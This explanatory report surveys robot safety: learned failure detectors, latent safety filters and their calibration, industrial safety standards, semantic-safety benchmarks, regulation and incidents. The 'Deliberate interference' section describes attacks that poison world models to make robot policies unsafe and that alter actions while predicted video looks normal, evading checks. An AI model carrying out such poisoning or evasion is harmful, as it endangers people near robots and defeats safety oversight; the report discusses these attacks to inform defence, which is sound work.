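Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, including Push-T, and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They provoked failures by changing, for example, the block size or the rope's starting shape. In the table, the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that triggered an alarm, and alarm time is a share of the maximum run length.

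| Condition for an alarm | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, looser threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 100 runs. With the looser threshold, FIPER would catch about 9 of the failures but also interrupt about 32 of the 90 successful runs, so about one alarm in five would be correct. With the stricter threshold, it would catch 7 failures and interrupt 14 successful runs, but the alarms would come later.

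These figures may somewhat overstate performance, because Römer and colleagues chose the type of threshold and the number of decisions to add up based on results from the same five tasks, though they did the same for the competing detectors. On Push-T, FIPER was no more accurate than Sentinel's comparison of chunks, but its alarms came earlier, at 32% of the longest run instead of 52%.

FIPER needs successful runs of each task it monitors. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) learns from several tasks and then monitors others, but its training requires failed runs as well as successful ones. A small network computes a failure score from the VLA's internal values just before they become an action. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond. Methods that compare chunks have to sample more than one, and sampling ten instead of one made the VLA π0 about 1.5 times slower.

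*SAFE* reports how often a detector gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. On simulated tasks absent from its training, SAFE's detector averaged 78%, compared with 65% for Sentinel's comparison of chunks. On new tasks with a real Franka arm, no detector exceeded 64%. The paper attributes this to the real tasks being more diverse, so their failures had less in common.

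Long runs can make a detector look better than it is. In LIBERO, failed runs continue until the time limit while successful ones stop early, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would seem perfect. *SAFE* avoids this by comparing scores at the length of each task's shortest run. Some alarms also come too late to prevent the failure. In two real examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

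### Finding the point of no return

After an alarm, the robot still has to choose what to do next. Stopping is often enough, but if the arm has already jerked up the bottom of an open bag of sweets, stopping won't prevent a spill. The robot has to avoid that movement before any spill is visible.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the latent safety filter for this purpose. A world model turns the camera image into a latent code *z*. A classifier, trained on images labelled as safe or failed, computes a margin ℓ(*z*), which is negative if the sweets have spilled. Reachability analysis then computes whether any series of actions can still keep the margin from becoming negative. The result is a safety value *V*, which satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

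*V*(*z*) = (1 − γ)ℓ(*z*) + γ min{ℓ(*z*), maxₐ *V*(*z*′)}

Here *z*′ is the code that the world model predicts after action *a*, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The minimum in this equation makes the value depend on the worst moment of the run, so later progress cannot make up for an earlier spill, as it can in an ordinary value function that adds up rewards.

Suppose the sweets are still in the bag and the margin is 0.5, but even the best available action leads to a state with a value of −0.2. With γ = 0.9, the current state's value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.13. Nothing has spilled yet, but the negative value means that the model predicts an unavoidable spill, so the filter intervenes. Intervening one step earlier would be better, so later versions of the filter check the state that a proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is too low, the robot carries out the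 fallback action, the one with the highest predicted safety value.

The discount factor makes the calculation possible but also makes its result slightly too optimistic. If the best next value is −0.05 instead of −0.2, the formula gives +0.005, and a filter with a threshold of zero would let the action pass. With γ = 0.9999, the formula would give the correct value of −0.05.

A latent code may contain hundreds of numbers, so calculating *V* for every possible code is impractical. Nakamura and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning inside the world model to learn both *V* and the fallback policy. This stage doesn't require the real robot to spill more sweets or anyone to demonstrate a recovery, but the world model's training data must include successes, random movements and failures.

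Nakamura and colleagues report 63.6% fewer safety violations with their filter than with an imitation-learned policy alone. On a real Franka arm, the filter corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled sweets from a bag, and it still worked with new bag colours and backgrounds. They note that even a perfectly computed safety value would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

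### The car that jumps to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows that a world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome outside its training data. A simulated toy car drives at constant speed and can only steer. It must avoid two danger zones, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the model predicts the result of driving into that zone, the predicted car suddenly appears in a safe place elsewhere.

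This hallucination causes the filter to fail. The classifier correctly labels the predicted position as safe, and the reachability calculation correctly shows that the car can stay safe from there. The action therefore gets a high value, although the real car would drive into the danger zone.

A check for unusual predicted states wouldn't reliably catch the error, because the car's predicted position looks normal. The unusual part is the transition, the combination of the car's state and the action. In a similar test, Seo and colleagues built a filter from an estimate of how common each latent code was in the training data, and it recognised only 56% of unsafe states. When the estimate covered the code and the action together, the filter recognised 87%.

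### Treating disagreement as danger

Their own filter, UNISafe, trains several small networks on the same recordings, each starting from different random weights, to predict the world model's next latent code. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where the recordings contain many examples and to differ where there are few. UNISafe uses this disagreement as its measure of epistemic uncertainty.

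Each network predicts a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread. The spread can represent randomness in the world, such as a block that may fall to either side, and more data wouldn't remove it. To separate this randomness from missing knowledge, UNISafe computes:

*u* = *H*(average of the predictions) − average of *H*(each prediction)

Here *H* is a form of entropy that is easy to compute for normal distributions. If two networks predict that a block will stop at 10 and 14 centimetres, each with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, *u* is 0.67. If both standard deviations are 4 centimetres, the predictions overlap heavily and *u* is 0.12. If the networks make identical predictions, *u* is zero however uncertain the outcome is.

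The filter then treats uncertain transitions as failures by replacing the margin with:

min{ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*)}

The threshold ε sets how much disagreement the filter allows, and κ is a positive scaling factor. For example, with a classifier margin of 0.5, κ = 1, ε = 0.3 and *u* = 0.67, the new margin is −0.37. The car's jump to safety therefore counts as a failure if the networks disagree about it by more than ε. The reachability calculation also uses the new margin, so the fallback policy learns to avoid uncertain transitions.

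In another car test, the data contained 1,000 expert runs that avoided a round obstacle and 50 random runs. The filter without uncertainty classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting states, in which the car was safe but heading for the obstacle, the first filter's fallback policy kept the car safe 63% of the time and UNISafe's did so 82% of the time. With at least 500 random runs in the data, the two filters classified states equally well. Accounting for uncertainty is evidently most useful when the recordings contain few failures, as recordings of real robots usually do.

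### Plucking blocks with and without a filter

Seo and colleagues then simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. They tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions. One version of UNISafe measured how much the networks' predicted means varied, without separating missing knowledge from randomness.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
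|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variation of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but replaced more than a third of the actions. The more cautious version in the last row had slightly fewer failures, but it left so many runs unfinished that it completed fewer tasks than the policy did without a filter. The failure rate alone is a poor way to compare filters, because a filter that never let the arm move would have the lowest rate.

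A safety filter that doesn't account for uncertainty can increase failures. A diffusion policy controlling the arm failed in 44% of runs on its own and in 51% with the ordinary latent filter. UNISafe reduced failures to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished. The fallback policy selects the action with the highest predicted safety, so it can exploit errors in the world model as a planner does.

Seo and colleagues also tested a milder remedy, penalising uncertainty while training the policy itself, but the resulting policy still failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe reduced failures to 26%, though many runs were again unfinished. In this task, the penalty alone was not an adequate substitute for a filter that can reject actions.

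In the real-robot test, the Franka arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movement without contact. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, this time with a filter. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

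This is strong evidence that UNISafe can stop movements that would topple that particular tower. But every replayed run was a known failure, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter would interrupt a good run. The blocks were also arranged in nearly the same way each time, and Seo and colleagues say the model can't reliably filter actions on towers with entirely different arrangements.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

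The results depend heavily on the threshold for disagreement. In a car test with no failures in the training data, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced recognition of unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced recognition of safe states to 85%.

Conformal calibration sets such a threshold from recorded runs. Suppose an engineer has 99 successful runs that were not used in training, and wants false alarms in at most 5% of similar runs. The detector scores each run, for example by the highest disagreement during the run, and the engineer takes the 95th smallest score as the threshold. The 99 scores divide the number line into 100 intervals, and a new run from the same source is equally likely to score in any of them. Five of these intervals lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

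In general, for *N* runs and an error rate α, the method takes the score with rank (1 − α)(*N* + 1), rounded up. It assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this assumption. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the scores' distribution.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have recorded. With any one set, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. Small sets also limit the choice of error rate. With ten runs, the rule for a 5% error rate would use the 11th smallest of ten scores, which doesn't exist. The lowest error rate that ten runs can support is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Römer and colleagues had only ten calibration runs for each real task and averaged their results over target rates from 1% to 10%,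 most of which were too low for ten runs to support.

UNISafe's guarantee is looser than the one in the example with 99 runs. A single noisy step could give a whole run a high score, so Seo and colleagues ignore a small share of the highest values in each run. For Jenga, the guarantee is that in at least 90% of familiar runs, at least 90% of the steps stay below the threshold. A familiar run of 100 steps could have ten false alarms and still meet this guarantee.

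None of these guarantees covers new hazards. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy a limit on false alarms. To bound the share of missed failures in the same way, engineers would need examples of those failures, which they don't have for hazards nobody has anticipated. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction because they all learned from the same recordings. Seo and colleagues point out that a prediction can be inaccurate even when the transition counts as familiar.

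### Choosing the danger at run time

A latent filter normally learns one definition of failure during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change that definition by showing the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid. For example, a robot sweeping a table may have to keep sweets out of one area today and sweep them into it tomorrow.

AnySafe replaces the failure classifier with a measure of how similar the current situation is to a picture of what the robot should avoid. Raw latent codes measured this similarity poorly, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a small network to pick out the features that matter, such as the objects' positions. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the picture to avoid, so one filter learns to handle many constraints.

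Here calibration uses labelled failures. People or measured positions determine which pairs of images are close enough to count as the same failure, and calibration sets the threshold to include at least a chosen share of those pairs. This limits missed failures, not false alarms, and only for failures like the labelled ones. The limit applies only to the similarity measure, not to the learned safety value or the fallback policy.

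In a car simulation, calibrating for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres kept the car at least 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres away on average, including a small extra margin. On a Franka arm, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards forbidden areas, and the objects came closer than the threshold less than 2% of the time. When the forbidden area lay between two areas for which they had trained ordinary filters, only AnySafe recognised the danger. However, the picture a user shows the robot must resemble images in the world model's training data. If those data contain no broken glass, for example, the user can't rely on the filter when showing the robot a picture of it.

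### When the fallback is uncertain too

The fallback policy is another learned network, so its action may be no more reliable than the one it replaces. Seo and colleagues therefore make the robot halt and ask for human help if the networks also disagree about the fallback action. The filter kept working when they changed the colour of the Jenga block slightly, and the robot halted when the images differed greatly from the training data.

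How safe it is to halt depends on the position in which the arm stops. An arm holding a half-removed block may be able to stay still until someone comes, but halting won't stop a tower that has already begun to fall. The decision to halt also depends on the learned measure of disagreement, whereas a stop triggered by certified safety functions in hardware does not.

Conditions can also change after calibration. *SAFE* set its thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, and false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five sets of tests. FIPER's stricter threshold gave false alarms in 16% of successful runs, above the highest target of 10%. The test included successful runs in altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover, and Römer and colleagues also used the same runs for training and calibration.

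A shift in conditions can cause false alarms, which operators can notice, but it can also produce failures with low scores, which trigger no warning. Engineers can recalibrate with new successful runs after moving a camera or retraining the policy. However, the filter also changes the conditions, because replacing an action may lead the robot into states that the calibration runs didn't contain. The threshold is therefore least certain just after the filter intervenes.

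## Safety when the robots work around people

A learned safety filter makes some accidents less likely, but its failure rate in unfamiliar situations is unknown. Engineers therefore look for protections that still work when the policy and the world model are wrong. They first consider each hazard separately, because a protection against one may not reduce another. Foam padding softens a blow from a robot's arm, for example, but it doesn't stop the robot from handing a child a cup of hot coffee.

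### Contact, falls and dropped loads

A moving arm has kinetic energy ½*mv*², where *m* is the moving mass and *v* the speed. If the moving mass is 5 kilograms, the energy is about 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second and 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second, so a speed limit greatly reduces the harm from a blow. A speed limit protects less against crushing, because a slow arm can trap a hand against a table while its motors keep pushing. Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, therefore often limit force as well. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives guidance on these limits.

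How much force is safe also depends on what touches the person. A push of 50 newtons spread over 5 square centimetres of padding gives a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, while the same push through a blade edge of 0.01 square centimetres gives 5,000. A general-purpose robot may hold a sponge in one task and a knife in the next, so a force limit that suits the empty gripper can be far too high when the robot holds a knife.

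Cutting the power stops an arm bolted to the floor, but it may make a legged robot collapse onto someone, because the robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes the Digit 5, a humanoid from Agility Robotics that stops or sits down when it detects a person too close. The robot can carry about 50 pounds (23 kilograms). A force limit on the arm does not protect people if the robot drops that load, which would land with about 225 joules after falling 1 metre, 90 times the energy of the 5-kilogram arm at 1 metre per second.

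### Slow decisions

A robot that recognises a danger correctly may still react too late. While it reacts and brakes, the person and the arm keep approaching each other. If the person walks at speed *v*ₚ, the arm moves at *v*ᵣ, the robot takes a time *t* to react and its brakes take a time *b* to stop the arm, the robot must begin reacting at a distance of at least:

*v*ₚ(*t* + *b*) + *v*ᵣ*t* + ½*v*ᵣ*b*

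The table assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, an arm speed of 0.5 metres per second and a braking time of 0.3 seconds.

| What triggers the stop | Reaction time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| A fast dedicated sensor | 0.1 s | 0.8 m |
| A diffusion policy with the real Push-T settings | 0.8 s | 2.2 m |
| A planner that takes 3 seconds per decision | 3 s | 6.9 m |

A robot that needs almost 7 metres of free space can't work beside anyone, so the emergency stop can't depend on the slower parts. General-purpose language models can be even slower. When Anthropic tested language models that chose a simulated robot's forces directly, it paused the simulator between decisions. Otherwise, many tests would have failed only because the models reacted too slowly.

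### Harmless words, dangerous scenes

Robots can harm people without colliding with them. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a hypothetical care home where someone asks a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath. A filter for dangerous words wouldn't flag the request, yet the water could scald a frail resident. Semantic safety is roboticists' term for whether an action is safe given what the objects are and who is present. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, robotics researchers similarly argue that efforts to align chatbots with human values don't carry over to robots because a robot's safety depends so much on context.

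The ASIMOV benchmarks test semantic safety. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the first one from real scenes and hospital injury reports, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They also used software to write "constitutions", sets of rules meant to steer a robot's behaviour. The best alignment rate they report is 84.3%, which means about one judgement in six was wrong.

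*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the ASIMOV-2.0 test. AI models turned reports collected by about 100 US hospitals into written scenarios and short videos for the test. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model being tested must choose the most likely injury from four options. In another part, the model receives a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and must point out the objects in an image that the robot can safely handle. The table shows results for leading models of September 2025.

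| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for three large models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | The same scenarios | 74% correct for the top models |
| Recognise the risk in a video | 287 generated videos | Accuracy 27% lower than on text for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40% lower for GPT-5 |
| Respect the robot's limits | 164 generated images | Limits violated in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

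The text score is the least relevant to a robot, which has to notice the pill among everything else in the room rather than read about it in a written scenario. The video and image scores are more relevant, and they were much worse.

Jindal and colleagues also asked the models for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for a person to walk more than a metre. The models kept to the robot's limits better when they had more time to reason, and smaller, faster models generally did worse. Improving a robot's safety judgement in these ways therefore slows its reactions.

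These models are a year old, and newer ones do better. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report gains on Google's tests of following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. Their model plans a task and leaves the movements to a VLA. They say the model halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. This is the company's own claim, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how often the model would miss someone.

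Google released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with this model. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands from the VLA, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. These are better tests for a working robot than whether it can name an injury, because they measure what the system does about a risk.

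Refusing or halting can be unsafe, however. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points to household tasks in which the instruction is neutral and the danger develops as the scene changes. If a towel slides towards the burner while a robot is frying an egg, a filter that only stops the arm would leave the towel by the burner. The robot should move the towel or turn off the heat.

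### Deliberate interference

Attackers can also cause a robot to fail. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on world action models (WAMs) and on world models that take text instructions. *BadWAM* (2026) reports that its attack substantially reduced task success in several WAMs. In some cases the robot's actions changed while the predicted future stayed comparatively stable, so checking only the predicted video could miss the attack.

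*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can use a world model to make a policy unsafe during training, even when the original recordings look safe. The paper demonstrated the complete attack on a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but only a proof of concept for VLAs. Developers who train policies on generated video therefore need to inspect that video as well as the recordings it came from.

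### How industrial safety is argued

Traditional industrial safety doesn't depend on the robot's main software being right. Engineers identify each hazard and add the simplest protective function they can. For example, if someone breaks a beam of light at the edge of the robot's cell, a separate circuit cuts power to the motors. The circuit has no information about the task, so a bad action chunk can't affect whether it cuts power.

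The engineers then state how often the protective function may fail. ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, defines five performance levels, from *a* to *e*. Level *d*, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A failure is dangerous if the protection would not work when someone needed it. Injuries should be rarer than such failures, because a person must also be in the way before anyone repairs the fault.

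Designers usually reach such low rates by duplicating parts. For example, a robot might have two stop circuits, each with one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and an automatic test that finds any fault within 24 hours. If the circuits fail independently, both fail between tests about (10⁻⁵)² × 24, or 2.4 times per billion hours. But if 2% of the failures have a shared cause, such as overheating, both circuits fail together about 200 times per billion hours. That rate still satisfies level *d*, but the shared cause accounts for nearly all the risk.

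This calculation is much harder for neural networks. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both miss a person in an unusual coat, so a second network may add little protection. A network can also make the same mistake every time it receives the same image, unlike a worn relay, which fails at random. The network's failure rate therefore depends on how often such images occur in a particular building.

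### What clean trials can prove

If engineers can't calculate a failure rate from the parts, they can try to measure it. When *n* independent trials pass without harm, the highest probability of harm per trial, *p*, that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 1,600 trials, about as many as in Google DeepMind's Veo study, *p* is 0.19%. A home robot that did 50 tasks a day and harmed someone in 0.19% of them would cause harm about every 11 days. Even 1,600 trials without harm, a large number for robot research, can't rule out that rate.

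The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is exp(−λ*T*). Setting this to 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3/λ, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot running continuously would need about 340 years. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the test needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

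Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal, or about 2% of what such a test needs. Even if no dangerous failures occurred, those hours would support only a claim of fewer than one per 22,000 hours. The earlier Digit models also had to work behind physical barriers, so their record is poor evidence of how a robot behaves within reach of people.

Larger fleets can collect operating hours faster. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. Together, they would reach three million hours in less than two days of continuous work. But these robots come from many companies and do different jobs, and a software update can introduce failures that didn't occur in the earlier hours. Hours inside a world model can replace real hours only if the model predicts the harm that would happen in reality.

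Rachman and colleagues also show how reliable a robot must be in everyday use. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Most may be harmless, but if only one mistake in 10,000 injured someone, the robot would cause an injury about every 100 days.

### Learned parts inside or outside the safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls. Most disagreement about the safety of robots near people is over which of these two designs to trust.

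Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for conventional protections that don't depend on the AI model's decisions at all. These would be zones around people that the robot's arms can't enter, and a physical emergency brake that stops the robot if its AI fails. Engineers can analyse these protections even if nobody fully understands the policy.

A robot has to know where people are before it can keep out of the zones around them. A laser scanner can detect an object 2 metres away, but it can't easily distinguish a person from a trolley. A robot that stops for every trolley is safe but gets little done, and staff may be tempted to switch off the protection. The zones also don't prevent harm from a robot's other actions, such as running a scalding bath for someone.

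NVIDIA argues for using AI inside the safety function because traditional safety was built for structured environments and no longer works once robots work outside cages. Its product, Halos for Robotics, combines a computer, an operating system and safety software. Part of the computer, called the "safety island", has its own power, clock and connections and is physically isolated from the processors that run the main AI models. One design also uses cameras mounted around the site, which may see a person the robot's own cameras can't. Agility is building the computer and operating system into its system for detecting people.

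NVIDIA sells this equipment, so its safety claims need independent support. The company cites assessments by the testing bodies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, and describes the safety island as capable of meeting SIL 3. This level of the IEC 61508 standard requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours of continuous operation. The rating covers the island's hardware and how engineers developed it, not whether a neural network running on the computer will recognise a person crouching behind a box.

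If ten people an hour approach a robot and its detector misses one approach in 10,000, the protection fails once every 1,000 hours. To meet the limit of one failure per million hours, the detector could miss no more than one approach in 10 million. An engineer could test the detector faster on recorded video than on a working robot, but the recordings would have to include the unusual clothing, postures and lighting that cause the misses.

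The two designs can be combined if the learned part can only make the robot more cautious. A neural network may slow the arm when it predicts that someone will walk into its path, but it can't cancel a stop from the conventional sensor. If the network fails, the person still has the conventional protection. A learned safety filter could be used in the same way. The robot still stops for trolleys, so this arrangement loses some of the productivity that NVIDIA promises. On present evidence, though, it is the easier design to defend, because nobody has to prove a failure rate for the network.

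Google DeepMind also combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. If three layers each missed 1% of dangers independently, all three would miss one danger in a million. If two of them used the same camera and always failed together, that would rise to one in 10,000.

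### Standards and law in late 2026

The published standards fit factory arms much better than home robots or humanoids. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current Part 1 of ISO 10218, covers robots in industrial environments. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so whoever installs the robot must also assess the tool, the task and the surroundings. It excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover a robot that folds laundry in a flat.

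Existing safety standards also leave a gap for humanoids in factories. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explained that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that actively balance, and that ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap for industrial robots. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project for a European version that began in January 2026.

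The rules for AI in safety functions are also unfinished. The 2024 ISO/IEC document is a technical report, which describes methods but sets no requirements. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow. ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 2, the guidance, keeps the distinction between AI inside a safety function and conventional protection around AI. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project listing.

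In the European Union, the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to apply from August 2, 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that the Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by certain safety laws.

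Only certain provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to AI in machinery, including industrial robots, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The European Commission must instead add the relevant AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, in time for them to apply from August 2, 2028. The EU adopted that regulation in 2023, and it generally applies from January 2027, so its ordinary safety requirements take effect well before the AI-specific ones. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a "safety component". That definition matters for parts such as a neural network that detects people and stops the robot.

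US law is less specific. A product liability lawyer writes in Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* that no coherent regulatory framework covers humanoids in American homes. The position paper *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* finds existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient. It recommends mandatory testing and certification, and clearer liability rules.

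For now, the main legal pressure may come from lawsuits after an injury. The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) reports that US courts increasingly apply product liability to software and AI systems. A revised EU directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, expressly applies strict liability to software and AI. An injured person would then have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

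### Deployments, injuries and lawsuits

Robots with learned parts already work on commercial sites, mostly apart from people. Agility operates in nine customer facilities, including sites run by Schaeffler, GXO Logistics and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. Its Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is its first model meant to work near people without barriers. The company's chief business officer told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. That is a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers, but it doesn't show that doing so is safe.

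The use of robots in homes is further behind. According to the Mondaq article, Figure AI began testing its third humanoid in homes in late 2025, and 1X Technologies started selling a home robot called NEO around the same time. NEO reportedly does 60–70% of its work autonomously, and a remote human operator does the rest, so its safety record will partly reflect the operators' judgement. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes humanoids in general as still far from ready for the home.

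Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in 2025 over his dismissal. Gruendel alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations false.

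Other disputes involve delivery robots. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a parking attendant is suing Starship Technologies over a 2023 incident in which she says one of its robots knocked her to the ground. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also describes a cyclist in New Jersey who plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company after a robot allegedly struck him.

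The clearest regulatory action involved cars. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because a software fault made them ignore road closure signs, according to The Legal 500. It filed the recall with the US road safety regulator.

None of these cases has established that a learned policy or a world model caused an injury. That is weak evidence of safety, because few robots of this kind have worked close to people and minor injuries seldom reach the news or the courts. The cause would also be hard to establish, since a robot could strike someone because its policy chose a bad action, its person detector failed or a motor controller malfunctioned. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need the camera images, the commanded actions and the safety system's log from the moments before the accident.
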